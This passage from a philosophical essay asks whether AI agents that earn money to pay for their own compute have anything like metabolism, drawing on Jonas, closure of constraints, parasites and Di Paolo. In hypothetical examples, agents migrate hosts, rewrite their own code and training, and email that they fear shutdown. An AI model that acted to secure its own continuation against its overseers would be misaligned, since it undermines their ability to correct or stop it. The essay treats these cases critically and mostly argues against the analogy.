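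Wyder and colleagues also had the robot replace a part. They programmed each link to contract and let go when its battery ran low, and compared this to programmed cell death in animals. The robot attached itself to a fresh link, dropped the "dead" one, which rolled down the slope, and was walking with the replacement after a little over six minutes. Unlike the tortoise and the EcoBots, this robot made what it took in part of its body.

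A human operator controlled the robot's links from a keyboard in all the physical experiments. The team tried the fold into a tetrahedron 37 times while it adjusted the course and the operator learned the controls. In 2,000 simulated runs with random commands, the links formed the flat shape 44.3% of the time but never a tetrahedron. Better software could presumably take over the steering, so the reliance on an operator is a weakness of the demonstration more than of the idea.

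A deeper limitation is that the links share no energy supply. Each has its own batteries, and the connectors don't transmit power, so a new link's charge can drive only that link. The robot has nothing like ATP, which any part of a cell can draw on, and it can't revive a link whose battery is flat. It also can't make links. People assemble each one, with its motors, batteries and circuit board, from more than $200 worth of materials, and the robot finds it complete. Boden would exclude the robot because it isn't biochemical, but someone who judges only by organization can also exclude it, because it produces none of its own parts.

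## Jonas on food, fuel and needful freedom

Boden distinguishes three senses of metabolism by what a system does with energy. Jonas started from matter, asking how an animal can remain the same animal while it replaces nearly everything in its body. His answer was needful freedom, an idea that Bardo's specification applies to its trading agents.

The idea goes back to letters Jonas wrote to his wife as a soldier in the Second World War, more than twenty years before *The Phenomenon of Life*. *Hans Jonas’ Philosophy of the Organism* quotes a letter in which he uses "freedom" in a "descriptive sense", for a basic feature of all life. Freedom in this sense has little to do with choice, and even a bacterium, which never deliberates, has it.

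### The argument step by step

Jonas's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. At any moment an organism consists of some particular matter, but it does not consist of the same matter for long.
2. Its form, the organization that makes it this organism, lasts because the organism keeps exchanging matter with its surroundings.
3. The form is therefore free of any particular matter. It can exist in these atoms today and in others next month.
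4. The organism cannot decline to use this freedom, because it dies if the exchange stops for good. Jonas calls its "can" a "must".
5. The new matter has to come from outside, so the organism must be open to a world around it and directed towards what it will need next.
6. It must take in some things and avoid others, which requires sensitivity to them. Events now count for or against its continuing, so it has a concern for its own existence.

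The first two steps depend on a contrast between living and lifeless things. In *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, Jonas writes that a stone is the same stone as yesterday in the sense that one could trace an unbroken path through space and time from where its matter was then to where it is now. A living thing's identity is instead "its own incessant production", and an organism that merely continued, as a stone does, would no longer be alive.

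Like an organism, a wave keeps its form while its matter changes, since it crosses a lake without carrying the water along. After considering waves and flames, Jonas concluded that lasting form is not enough to make something an organism. It must also have what he called an internal identity, meaning that something in it keeps it going. In the letters, he writes that a living form draws matter in, expels it and builds itself from it, rather than just letting it flow through.

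In the last two steps, Jonas moves from chemistry to something like a point of view. His example in the letters is a single-celled creature that bumps into another body. A billiard ball would only be pushed away, but the creature senses the contact and approaches or withdraws. For animals that move about, food is often some distance away. In his review *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, Di Paolo explains that for Jonas, perception and movement deal with this distance, while desire and fear belong to the time between needing something and getting it.

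The step from selecting to sensing is the weakest. "Sensitive" may mean only that a system responds differently to different things, as a thermostat does. Jonas also means that the system has at least a trace of feeling, and it isn't obvious that selective behaviour requires any.

### Why food is more than fuel

Jonas distinguishes eating from refuelling by saying that "food is more than fuel". In *The Phenomenon of Life* he compares an organism with an engine. Petrol goes in and exhaust comes out, but the petrol never becomes a piston or a cylinder wall. If nobody feeds the engine, "it is then the same machine at a standstill". A starving mouse, by contrast, breaks down its own muscle to stay alive. Engines also wear out, but their replacement parts come from a factory and a mechanic fits them.

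The philosopher of biology Nicholson uses the term "machine conception of the organism" for the habit of describing living things as machines. The makers of self-funding agents reverse the metaphor and describe machines as living things. This is most convincing to someone who thinks of food only as fuel, because an animal then looks like an engine with a tank, and a program with a bank balance looks much like an animal.

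By Jonas's standard, most of what an agent buys is fuel. When the legal-summary agent pays two cents for a model call, the electricity becomes heat in the provider's building and the summary goes to the customer. If the payments stop, the weights and stored code do not change.

The comparison with an engine is slightly unfair, though, because some of the text the agent buys goes into its memory database and identity file, whereas exhaust never becomes part of a car. So buying inference can contribute to the agent's makeup, and how much depends on which part one looks at.

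### The best case for the agent

A defender can point out that no engine moves itself into a new body. Suppose the legal-summary agent runs on a rented machine in Frankfurt and the host raises its price. The harness rents a machine in Oregon, copies the code, memory and wallet key to it, starts the program there and lets the old lease lapse. A month later another company offers a better model for less money, and the harness starts sending its prompts to that model.

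The agent now runs on none of the chips it ran on before, but its customers still pay the same wallet and get summaries in the format they asked for in the spring. The agent always needed some machine, and it needed some model whenever it had work to do, but it didn't depend on any particular machine or model. This sounds a lot like needful freedom.

It also doesn't matter much that the agent changes its hardware all at once, while a mouse replaces its proteins a few at a time. In *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas*, the biologists Dheur and Saupe (2019) mention a sea squirt, *Botryllus schlosseri*, that resorbs and replaces its whole body every two weeks.

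The agent also has to deal with a world outside itself. It cannot produce customers, and between needing more compute and getting it, it must find a job, write a summary and wait for payment. This resembles the gap between hunger and food that Jonas sees in animals. But Di Paolo points out that an animal can cross this gap only because its metabolism has already stored the energy for moving, so the resemblance can't settle whether buying compute is like metabolism, because it already presupposes an answer.

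### Having a carrier and renewing a body

The trouble with this case is that it also fits a poem. The scrolls that first carried the *Iliad* are gone, but the poem survives in other copies. It is free of any particular copy but needs some copy to survive, and nobody concludes that it is alive. A single scroll in a dry cave could preserve it for centuries, so the poem can change its material but does not last by doing so.

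An agent that buys its compute could stay on one machine for years and never change hosts. Its regular payments only extend the lease on the machine it already has. The agent meets its need by paying rent and exercises its freedom by occasionally moving, and these are separate acts. In a mouse, need and freedom belong to one process, because the food the mouse has to eat supplies the matter that replaces its old matter. Jonas's argument depends on this unity. Without it, "needful freedom" would describe anything that has running costs and could move elsewhere, such as a company that rents its office.

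One way to test whether a form exists through exchange is to stop the exchange. Suppose someone copies the agent's files to a disk, pays for nothing for a year and then restarts the program. It resumes with the same code, memory and key. In the letters, Jonas treats a single instant of an organism as an abstraction that leaves out its life, because the living form exists only over time, in one set of materials after another. But a copy of the agent's stored state contains everything the agent needs to resume.

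But some organisms also pass this test. Clinics keep human embryos in liquid nitrogen for years, and some later grow into children. A frozen embryo exchanges almost nothing with its surroundings and still keeps its form. Jonas could reasonably, it seems, reply that the embryo is not living while it is frozen, only able to live again. But he would then have to give up the claim that a living form disappears whenever its exchange stops. So the disk counts against the agent less than it first appears to. The clearer difference is that the thawed embryo starts building itself from what it takes in, while the restarted agent goes back to using a machine.

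A defender could also identify the agent with the running process rather than the files. The process ends when the machine stops, so it does depend on a continuing supply of compute. This is a better candidate, but it makes the agent more like the wave, which also exists only while water carries it. The remaining question is whether the agent helps to keep itself running.

### Who carries out the exchange

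The agent does some of the work of moving to a new host. Its harness chooses the host, signs the payment and copies the files, whereas a poem relies entirely on scribes to copy it. In this respect the agent resembles a hermit crab, which lives in an empty snail shell and moves to a bigger one as it grows. The crab doesn't depend on any particular shell, but it usually needs one, and it carries out the move itself.

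Still, the crab did not make the shell, and the shell never becomes part of its body. The crab has needful freedom because of what its tissues do with its food, and it would have that freedom even without a shell. An agent that changes servers is only changing shells unless something in it does what the crab's tissues do. Its code and files don't, because they last without any work by the agent.

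According to Di Paolo, Jonas objects that goal-seeking machines get their purposes from somebody else, and that these purposes do not feed back into what the machines consist of. A self-funding agent has more feedback than a chess program, because it must earn enough to keep running. But its earnings affect only whether it operates, and Jonas requires feedback into what it consists of. Di Paolo leaves open whether a system without a metabolism could have purposes of its own, so an agent that lacks needful freedom might still have them on some other basis.

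Changing the model raises a different problem. A liver cell keeps its form when it replaces a worn-out protein because the new copy normally has the same amino acid sequence and does the same job. But an agent whose harness switches it to another model, as happens in the low-compute tier, may misread a contract that it would have understood the day before.

If the model counts as the agent's matter, the form that survives a change of model is only a key, some code and some text files, small enough to fit on a memory stick. If the model counts as part of the form, changing the model changes the form, and the agent was never free of its model in Jonas's sense. A defender of the analogy could argue for either option, but can't claim both a rich form and the freedom to change models.

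He might answer that a caterpillar changes its form and remains the same animal. Jonas can't easily object, since he says little about such changes. Dheur and Saupe criticise him for focusing mainly on the mature organism that keeps itself steady and leaving out growth and development. They note that the zoologist Willi Hennig divided the individual into momentary "carriers" of its characteristics, partly to deal with metamorphosis in insects.

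So an agent might survive a change of model. But the caterpillar's own cells build the butterfly from material the caterpillar ate, whereas a company trained the agent's new model before the agent had any use for it.

### The exemption for DNA and nerve cells

In his essay on metabolism, Jonas holds that an organism has no inert material core that could ground its identity. He added an appendix with an exception that seems to help the defender of agents with frozen weights. Dheur and Saupe report that he describes DNA as a closed system that controls the metabolism of the rest of the cell without taking part in it, like a catalyst that stays unchanged. For multicellular animals he adds nerve cells, because he believed that the body never replaces them, and he regards their nuclei as a true physical constant.

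He still concludes that an organism's identity as a living thing differs from the identity of its matter, even if a small part of that matter is not replaced.

Model weights closely fit Jonas's description of DNA, since they too shape everything around them without changing. The body's other long-lived molecules already show that frozen weights alone don't count against the agent, and Jonas's text supports the same conclusion.

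Jonas's exemption helps the defender only a little, though. It applies to one part of a cell whose other parts constantly exchange matter, so it could help an agent only if the agent's other parts did the same. Otherwise the exemption would also cover the engine, since its cylinders shape everything it does and the fuel does not remake them. A cell also carries its own DNA, which its parent cell copied, while a provider usually keeps an agent's weights and may run the same file for thousands of unrelated customers.

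Jonas reached his exemption partly by leaving out mutation and the copying of DNA. He set aside mutation as an abnormal incident, and copying because he took a cell's life to run from the division that produces it to the division that ends it. But copying involves a large exchange of matter. In 1958 Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl grew bacteria on heavy nitrogen and then switched them to ordinary nitrogen. After one division, each DNA molecule consisted of one old strand and one new strand. Jonas's limits on a cell's life also don't suit every organism. When baker's yeast divides, a small new cell buds off from a larger one, and it would be odd to say that the larger cell has died.

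Even between divisions DNA is less isolated than Jonas believed. Dheur and Saupe list several ways in which cells work on it:

- Enzymes repair damaged stretches.
- Cells attach small chemical groups to DNA, a process called methylation. It depends on the rest of the cell's metabolism and affects which genes are active, so the system is not closed.
- The ends of chromosomes break down and the cell replaces them, even when it is not dividing.
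- Mitochondria copy their own DNA independently of the DNA in the nucleus.

This makes the comparison between DNA and model weights less helpful to the defender, because a cell maintains and adjusts its DNA, whereas ordinary use leaves a weights file unchanged.

The evidence on nerve cells is weaker. Dheur and Saupe cite an estimate that an adult human produces 700 new neurons a day in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Researchers made the estimate by dating cells using radioactive carbon from nuclear bomb tests. Others have looked for new neurons in adult human brains and found few or none. Even at 700 a day, eighty years would add only about 20 million neurons to the brain's roughly 86 billion. Jonas was wrong if he meant that adults never produce new neurons, but he was close to right about most neurons, at least as whole cells.

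Dheur and Saupe also ask why Jonas chose DNA and the brain as his two exceptions. The lens of the eye and the tendons change almost as little, and some animals replace hardly any cells as adults. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, for example, keeps its 959 body cells throughout adulthood. Dheur and Saupe suggest that Jonas picked DNA and the brain because modern people tend to regard them as the seat of individual identity. Jonas's argument depends on whether an agent as a whole maintains itself, but people may similarly look for its identity in its model weights because they are its most impressive part.

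### Does Jonas project human feelings onto cells?

The objections so far assume that Jonas's account of life is right and concern whether an agent meets it. Other critics reject the account because they think Jonas reads the inner life he knows from himself into cells. *Encounter and Otherness* discusses the charge that his interpretation of metabolism is a "theory of projection", and finds the charge partly misguided but useful for exposing ambiguities in his view.

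Jonas invites the charge in his essay on metabolism, where he imagines God as a perfect mathematician who knows the position of every particle but has no body. He argues that such a mind would see matter passing through a shape and miss that something is alive. People recognise life, on his account, because they are alive themselves. He concludes that "life can be known only by life".

The critics reply that this explains, at most, where people get the idea of an inner side, and doesn't show that they are right to apply it to a bacterium. A child may get the idea of anger from her own tantrums and still be wrong to apply it to a thunderstorm.

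Jonas's defenders answer that his argument starts from the fact that organisms metabolise, not from human feelings. On their reading, he reasons from this fact that constant exchange requires activity, which must be selective and directed towards future needs. This answer works well for those steps, but less well for the claim that selection requires sensitivity in the sense of feeling. There the argument again seems to draw on what hunger and pain are like for us.

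Some of Jonas's defenders go further and argue that we can't understand metabolism without attributing an inner identity to the organism. They admit that a chemist can list all of a cell's reactions without mentioning an inner identity, but they say the list alone gives no reason to regard those reactions as one thing keeping itself going. However, we may need the idea of an inner identity to understand a cell even if the cell doesn't have one. Jonas also doesn't explain how chemistry gives rise to an inner identity. The theory of autopoiesis is more promising here, because biologists can look for a self-producing network from the outside.

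Another reply appeals to direct encounters. On this view, we see a lizard as alive from the start rather than inferring it from the lizard's movements. *Encounter and Otherness* argues that this theme is missing from *The Phenomenon of Life* but that an earlier manuscript of Jonas's fills some of the gaps.

If the reply were enough to justify the attribution, self-funding agents would qualify much too easily. A program that emails someone to say that it has eight cents left and is afraid of being shut down can give a strong impression of a creature in need, but a single line of code with no language model could send the same email.

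The projection objection does not help the agent either way. If the critics are right, Jonas has not shown that even a bacterium is concerned for its existence, so his argument can't support the concern in Bardo's specification.

If Jonas is right, a defender can at least say that people are badly placed to judge programs. People know from within what it is to be alive, but not what it is to be a software agent, so they might miss an inner side that is really there, as the bodiless God misses life. That is a reason to be cautious about denying that agents have an inner side, but not a reason to think they do. Jonas attributes an inner identity to organisms because they last only by constantly remaking themselves, and he thinks something must be doing the remaking. The agent's files last on a disk without remaking themselves, as a stone lasts on a beach, so their lasting gives no reason to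 look for an inner identity.

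## Which of the agent's parts the payment renews

It is easier to check where a system's parts come from than whether the system has an inner identity. Metabolism renews a part when the system's own network of processes makes or repairs that part, and the part helps the network to run. A liver enzyme meets both conditions. A pacemaker does not, because the body did not make it, and neither does a kidney stone, which the body makes but which does not help the body run.

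A payment might renew some of an agent's parts and leave others unchanged, so we have to apply the test to each part separately.

### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio's *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015) gives a precise version of this test. It starts from the difference between what a process uses up and what only shapes it. Leonardo Bich's *Biological Organization* (2024) illustrates the difference with a pipe that carries water from a pond across some hills to a tank. The pipe is a *constraint* on the flow because the water would not reach the tank without it, and carrying the water does not change the pipe.

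More exactly, suppose that a process turns A into B and that this takes a characteristic time τ. Then C is a constraint on the process at the time scale τ if

1. A turns into B differently under the influence of C than without it, and
2. the features of C that make this difference stay the same over the time τ.

The time scale matters because most of what shapes a cell's processes eventually wears out. For example, an enzyme that attaches an amino acid to a small carrier molecule called transfer RNA changes shape while it works, but then returns to its original shape. On the scale of one reaction, it is therefore a constraint. On a longer scale, it breaks down and the cell has to make another. A ribosome, the cell's protein-building machine, does this by reading a strand of messenger RNA and joining amino acids in the order the strand specifies. This uses up neither the ribosome nor the strand,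 so both are constraints on making the enzyme. In such a case, Montévil and Mossio say that the enzyme *depends on* them.

The ribosome needs the enzyme too, because it takes its amino acids from the loaded carriers. It also contains dozens of proteins that other ribosomes built in the same way. The cell therefore needs the enzyme to make new ribosomes and ribosomes to make new enzyme.

A set of constraints has closure when each member depends directly on at least one other member, at least one other member depends on it, and the set cannot be split into two separate closed sets. Roughly, a member depends directly on a second if the second acts on the last step in making some feature that the first needs. The set excludes anything that helps maintain it but that it does not maintain, like D in the opening example of the ring A, B and C. It also excludes anything it produces that does not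 help it.

Closure of constraints requires that the production of every component be traceable within the system. A cycle in which each process starts the next is not enough. Rain fills rivers, rivers fill the sea, and the sea evaporates into clouds that bring rain, but the clouds do not make the ground that channels the rivers or the sun that drives the evaporation. The philosopher Justin Garson offered panic attacks as a counterexample to accounts of this kind, since panic sustains itself without benefiting the sufferer. *Biological Organization* replies that panic does not produce the bodily structures that make it possible, so it is a cycle without closure of constraints.

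### The earning loop and the parts it runs through

The agent's loop of earning and paying looks much like the water cycle, since each step starts the next. Several things shape this flow without being used up, including the model weights, the processors, the harness code and the wallet's key. The money is not one of them, because spending uses it up. For the analogy with metabolism to hold, the loop has to keep going, and something in it also has to make or repair the things that shape it.

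In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) grant that agents built on language models have memory, tools and feedback from their surroundings, but write that these loops "do not regenerate the constraints that make those loops possible". They also object that the agents depend on outside energy, which is a poor objection because every organism does too. Their further claim that no algorithm could fully capture closure is much more disputed, and their point about constraints does not depend on it. The point about constraints is largely right, but they apply it to the agent as a whole, and it fits some parts better than others.

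The model's weights are the clearest example of a part that the payment doesn't renew. They shape every output, and a company made them before the agent existed. The agent can choose which model to call, but no step in its loop makes or repairs one.

The rented machine is a harder case, because the hosting company spends some of its customers' rent on repairs. Suppose it has 10,000 customers who each pay 60 cents a day. If the agent leaves, the company loses one ten-thousandth of its income, and a technician still replaces a broken fan. Montévil and Mossio say that one constraint depends on another only if its relevant features would not appear without the process that the other constrains. The machine would have a working fan without this agent's rent, so by this criterion it does not depend on the agent.

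The wallet's key is a constraint on payments, since signing a transfer uses the key without changing it. The harness, which is part of the agent's own code, generated the key at the first start, but no later payment renews it. If the key is lost, the agent cannot recreate it.

The memory database and the identity file come closest to meeting the definition. Suppose the legal-summary agent's identity file contains a line describing it as a specialist in tenancy law. With this line in every prompt, the model tends to accept tenancy jobs, and the harness saves a record of each. After fifty such jobs, the model, with these records in its prompt, rewrites the line to describe the agent as a specialist in deposit disputes. Reading the file doesn't change it, so it is a constraint on the turns in which the harness uses it. The records are a constraint on the rewriting. Each has helped to produce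 the other, so if the definition is read literally, they might form a small closed set.

This loop of self-production is real but thin, and the inference that the agent buys drives it. A household's shopping list and its note of what has run out shape each other's next version in the same way, though a person does all the writing. Montévil and Mossio allow a closed set to rely on constraints outside it, so one can't dismiss the two files just because a provider's model writes them. But a cell's closed set includes the machinery that builds its parts, whereas the agent's includes only text. Closure also wouldn't make the files alive, since Montévil and Mossio say that a system with closure need not be an organism.

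One could also argue that the running process and the harness code are self-produced. The strength of that argument depends on what the agent rents and what it rewrites.

### What the money buys and what the inference changes

Rent buys access to a machine for a period, and the fee for a model call buys a number of tokens. The agent itself changes only afterwards, and only if the harness stores some of the model's output instead of sending it to a customer. So the money ordinarily buys continued access to outside services, and a small part of what they return becomes part of the agent.

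In the worked budget, the agent spends $4.60 a day, including $4 on 200 model calls. If ten of those calls led to a new identity file, a tidier memory or a change in the code, the agent would spend 20 cents a day, about 4% of its budget, on inference that rebuilds part of itself. The figure is invented, and a harness that required frequent revisions could make it much higher.

Boden's strongest sense of metabolism requires a budget for upkeep as well as for behaviour. An agent could divide its money between work and upkeep, but most of the upkeep would be rent, which maintains a right to use somebody else's machine. Boden adds that metabolism generates and maintains the distinction between the organism's own matter and that of other things. Nothing the agent buys does this. Its files occupy part of a disk that may also hold other customers' files, and if the hosting company moves the agent's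 files to another disk, the agent neither gains nor loses any matter of its own.

### From a hosted model to owned hardware

An agent can pay for much more than tokens, and the more of its parts it pays for, the stronger the analogy with metabolism. The analogy is weak when the agent's harness runs for free on its creator's laptop and the agent pays only for calls to a hosted model. In that case, the agent produces its memory entries and its identity file. These can affect its conduct a good deal, because a model responds to the text in its prompt without any change to its weights. But the calls don't change the model that writes this text, and the agent's earnings don't pay for the laptop.

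When the agent also rents its machine, its money sustains the running process, which would otherwise stop. This process can reasonably be counted as part of the agent, so the payments do sustain something of the agent's own. The process also helps to keep itself going, as a candle flame does, because each step of the program leaves the machine ready for the next. But a flame does not produce its wick. *Biological Organization* makes the same point about hurricanes and whirlwinds, which persist for a time but do not produce their own components. Unlike a flame, the agent earns the money for its supply, but it has produced neither the processor nor the electricity.

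#### Rewriting its own harness

Conway Research says an Automaton can install tools, change its heartbeat schedule and create new "skills", as well as edit its code. Suppose the legal-summary agent keeps failing on scanned contracts because its harness can only read typed text. The model writes a few lines of code that convert scans to text, the harness adds them to itself, and the agent starts earning fees it would have lost. The agent's own network has produced a working part that helps the network run, so at least those lines of code pass the test.

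A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, often translates its own source code to produce its next version. Programmers have long worked this way, and nobody considers a compiler an organism because of it. The agent goes further, because it starts the change itself and pays for the inference that writes the new code. But the change is more an improvement than a repair. A cell makes a new enzyme because the old one has broken down, whereas the agent's old code was intact but inadequate. The agent comes closest to repair when it rewrites its code to match a provider's new request format.

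Self-editing could also affect how the agent regulates itself. *Biological Organization* argues that closure alone doesn't account for a living system, because a cell must also switch its activities on and off as needed. Bacteria, for example, can make the amino acid tryptophan but usually take it from their surroundings when they can. When tryptophan is present, it activates a repressor protein that binds to the bacterium's DNA and blocks production of the enzymes that make more. When tryptophan runs out, the repressor detaches and production starts. The bacterium makes the repressor itself, which the book treats as a requirement because the control would otherwise come from outside. An agent's survival tiers fail this requirement as long as a programmer wrote the rule. If the agent rewrote the rule after a bad month, it would have made its own regulator, though the model that wrote the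 new rule would still have come from elsewhere.

#### Paying for its own training

The alterations that Conway Research lists do not include the model's weights, but an agent with enough money could change those too. It could take a model whose weights are public, rent processors for a few hours, and train the model on its past summaries and its customers' corrections. Training runs the model on an example, measures the error L, and moves each weight w slightly in the direction that reduces it:

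w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The harness would then switch to the new weights, their summaries would bring in new corrections, and the agent could use these for the next round. Here the agent's work changes the part that does most of its work, which makes this the strongest case of self-production in software.

An agent that pays to train its model may still have produced only a small part of it. Low-rank adaptation, a common way to save money on training, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the new table is W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training sets the 65,536 numbers in B and A, about 0.4% as many as the 16.8 million the agent received in W. Training all of W would change more of the weights, but mostly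 by small amounts, and the model's ability to use English would still come from the company that first trained it.

Organisms also start with parts they did not make. A fertilised egg contains ribosomes from the mother, and *Biological Organization* accepts that an organism may inherit some of its constraints from a parent. But the organism then builds most of its constraints itself, including new ribosomes, while the agent keeps nearly everything it was given. This objection would not apply to an agent that trained a complete model from random numbers, but doing so would cost far more than any agent with a public record has earned.

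It also matters who does the training. If the agent sends its records to a company and gets back a finished model, it has bought a part rather than made one, like a patient who earns the money for a hip replacement. If it runs its own training code on rented processors, the code and the records are constraints on the process, and the agent has a better claim to have made the resulting model. Even then, training resembles learning more than eating. An animal that learns where food is changes its brain, but its metabolism keeps the brain in working order whether it learns anything or not.

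#### Owning the hardware and paying for repairs

Finally, suppose the agent owns its server, leaving aside whether the law would allow it. The power supply fails. A new one costs $80 and a technician charges $120. If the agent has saved $200 and set up an automatic order for the repair, the server runs again. Otherwise it stays off. No company will make this repair for the sake of its other customers, so the server depends on the agent's earnings in a way that a rented one did not. Those earnings pay to replace a physical part, which then helps the agent earn the money for the next repair.

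An apartment building is in a similar position. Rent pays for roof repairs, and a sound roof keeps the tenants who pay the rent. Nobody says the building metabolises, because builders repair the roof and factories make the tiles. The agent likewise relies on a technician to do the repair and a factory to make the power supply.

The agent could take over these jobs one at a time. It might control a robot arm that swaps the parts, then machines that make the parts, then machines that make those machines. At some point the objection that others do the producing would no longer apply, and someone who judges by organization would have little reason not to call this "metabolism". By then, though, the agent would be buying much less, because it wouldn't need to buy the parts it made. The best analogue of an animal would be an agent that bought only electricity and raw materials, as an animal takes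 in food, and made the rest.

### Organisms that live off others

This standard may seem unfair, because no animal makes everything it needs either. Humans cannot make vitamin C, or nine of the amino acids in their proteins. A tapeworm has no gut and absorbs food that its host has already digested. *Enterocytozoon bieneusi*, a single-celled parasite of the human intestine, has lost the genes for breaking down sugar, and appears to take ready-made ATP, the molecule that cells use for energy, from the cells it infects. It therefore lacks the ability to make its own ATP, which seemed to separate a cell from an agent.

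All of these organisms still build themselves from what they take. The parasite uses its host's ATP to make its own proteins on its own ribosomes. It depends heavily on others but still produces itself, so the agent's lack of self-production counts against it, but its dependence does not.

For about four hours, three times a week, a dialysis machine removes waste from a patient's blood that the kidneys can no longer remove. The patient would die without the machine, but the patient's body neither made it nor repairs it. A patient who pays for dialysis out of wages has the same loop as the agent, in which work brings in money, money buys a service, and the service makes more work possible. The patient also metabolises, but the loop is not the metabolism. If a relative took over the bills, the loop would end and the patient's liver would go on making enzymes.

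Sukunaarchaeum, a microbe that Ryo Harada, Takuro Nakayama and colleagues reported in 2025, is a harder case. Its genome has only about 238,000 letters, compared with about 4.6 million in a common gut bacterium. Most of its genes are for copying DNA and making RNA and proteins, and geneticists class almost none of them as metabolic. It presumably gets its amino acids, its other building blocks and perhaps its energy from a host.

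Sukunaarchaeum appears to have lost the genes for making and breaking down small molecules, which geneticists call metabolic genes, but to have kept those for assembling proteins. Protein assembly is a large part of how a cell builds itself, and it counts as metabolism in the sense used here. The organism is therefore a weaker counterexample than it first seems to the claim that life requires metabolism, and a weaker precedent for a program that buys everything it needs. The agent, by contrast, obtains its own income, which is at least a little like finding food, but has almost none of the machinery that would turn what it obtains into parts.

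Viruses are a borderline case. A virus has no ribosomes, so the infected cell builds the virus's proteins, following instructions in the viral genes. Some of these proteins then help to copy the genes, so the genes and proteins help to produce one another, using the cell's machinery. Biologists have argued for decades about whether viruses are alive, and many who say they aren't cite the lack of a metabolism as a reason. An agent that rewrites its own code on a rented machine is in roughly the same position, since its identity file and memory help to produce one another using someone else's machinery. Someone who counts a virus as having a borrowed metabolism could say the same of the agent, but would also have to say it of agents that pay nothing, since a virus pays nothing.

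### Drawing the boundary wider

Perhaps the right unit is the agent together with its provider. That system includes the weights, the machines and the technicians, and it can repair its own servers and train its own models.

Biologists do sometimes draw a boundary around partners. When two organisms depend directly on each other, Montévil and Mossio say that closure belongs primarily to the pair. To tell the partners apart, they suggest starting with a region of space V inside one cell, expanding it, and counting the dependencies between constraints within it, K(V). K climbs steeply as the region takes in the first cell, levels off at its edge, and climbs again when the region reaches the second. Each steep climb marks an organism. The proposal is preliminary, and they illustrate it only with two highly simplified cells. If the region started from an agent's files instead, it would take in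 a few dependencies between pieces of text, and then a server whose chips and fans do not produce one another. K would hardly rise until the region included people and factories.

A self-maintaining system that included the agent and its compute provider would also have to include the companies that supply the provider's chips and power, those companies' own suppliers, and the farms that feed their staff. The system would then be something like the whole industrial economy. That economy may well maintain itself, but the members that metabolise are the people, and the agent is one customer among millions.

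Montévil and Mossio discuss a miniature economy in which some people hunt and others cook. Each group needs the other, but Montévil and Mossio suppose that the dependence on hunting is indirect, because other processes come between the hunt and the upkeep of anyone's body. They therefore deny that the hunters and cooks together have closure in the strict sense. Requiring direct dependence would also exclude an agent and its provider, but this is not a strong argument on its own, since they admit that they offer no theoretical justification for the requirement. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) concede that symbioses and ecosystems might have closure but consider it highly unlikely beyond the biological realm. It is hard to say whether an economy falls beyond that realm, because it contains so many organisms.

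A large population of agents might matter to a provider even though one agent does not. A single cell in the wall of a blood vessel barely affects blood flow, but many together form the tube that channels it. If thousands of agents paid for the servers they ran on, the servers would depend on them collectively. Even this has not clearly happened so far at Conway Cloud. Wen writes in Conway Research's documentation that he bought more servers himself so that there would be "more homes for automatons". If it did happen, the self-maintaining system would be the population together with the company, just as the whole body, rather than any one cell in the vessel's wall, maintains the vessel.

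The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann offered the boldest version of the wider boundary. He borrowed the idea of autopoiesis from biology and argued in the 1980s that the economy is a self-producing system whose components are payments. A payment is over as soon as it happens, so the economy lasts only if new payments keep following. They do, because each payment lets the recipient pay someone else and leaves the payer less able to pay, so the payer has to earn again. For example, a customer pays the agent, the agent pays its host, and the host pays the electricity company. On this view, the agent's payments are parts of a network that produces its own parts.

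However, this network produces payments, and the system that reproduces itself is the economy. Luhmann placed even human beings outside the economy, in its environment, and an agent would presumably be there with them. A parking meter takes part in the chain just as an agent does, since its takings pay someone's wages. Boden notes that the abstract idea of autopoiesis can apply to firms and whole societies, none of which are organisms. So even if Luhmann is right about payments, it follows only that the agent belongs to a system that renews itself, not that the agent metabolises.

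Sometimes a wider boundary is still the right one. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria, but the cell now makes most of their proteins from genes in its nucleus, and they make most of its ATP. It would therefore be artificial to ask whether a mitochondrion maintains itself alone. A program and a data centre would be in a similar position if the program scheduled the repairs, ordered the chips and trained the models, and the data centre could not run without it. It would then make sense to ask whether the data centre, including its staff and suppliers, maintained itself as a whole. A provider does not depend in this way on an agent that rents one of its thousands of machines and can leave at the end of the month without anyone at the company noticing.

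## What decays when the payments stop

An agent stops running almost as soon as it can't pay for compute. An animal without food also stops, and then its body decays. If buying compute is like metabolism, some part of the agent should also decay once the payments end, and it should decay because the agent's own activity no longer maintains it.

### Why closure was not enough for Di Paolo

Di Paolo's definition of an autonomous system in *Extended Life* (2008) requires both operational closure and precarious circumstances. Circumstances are precarious if the system's component processes, when isolated, would tend to run down without the organization of the whole "in an otherwise equivalent physical situation".

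That last phrase is needed because nearly any process stops if conditions change enough. Boiling a bacterium ends its chemistry without showing that the reactions depended on one another. A proper test keeps the temperature, the chemicals and the sugar supply the same and removes only the cell's organization. If someone breaks the bacterium open in a warm dish of the same nutrients, the enzymes drift apart, nothing replaces the ones that break down, and the reactions gradually stop.

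Di Paolo added this requirement because closure alone is too easy to achieve. He mentions artificial neural networks, where a pattern of activity can sustain itself, and Bittorio, a simulated ring of simple units that change state according to their neighbours. Patterns in either might count as operationally closed. But the rules that turn one state into the next don't depend on the patterns, and would still apply if the patterns disappeared.

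The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of squares, each live or dead, that all update together. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) sets out the rules. A live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead square becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live.

In the Game of Life, four live squares arranged in a two-by-two "block" each have three live neighbours, so they all survive. If a player deletes one, the gap has three live neighbours, so the square comes back at the next step. According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), the cognitive scientist Randall Beer studied the block and two other patterns in depth and found that all three meet Maturana and Varela's conditions for autopoiesis. Yet a block alone on the grid will stay there for ever, and it does nothing to keep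 the game's rules in force.

The systems Di Paolo has in mind maintain themselves without such a layer of rules outside them. A precarious network "enables itself" because its processes maintain the conditions that each of them needs to last. Its own components also threaten it. A cell's membrane consists of molecules that leak and break, so the cell constantly works against tendencies in its own material. Without this threat, he writes, there would be no life, only "indifferent permanence".

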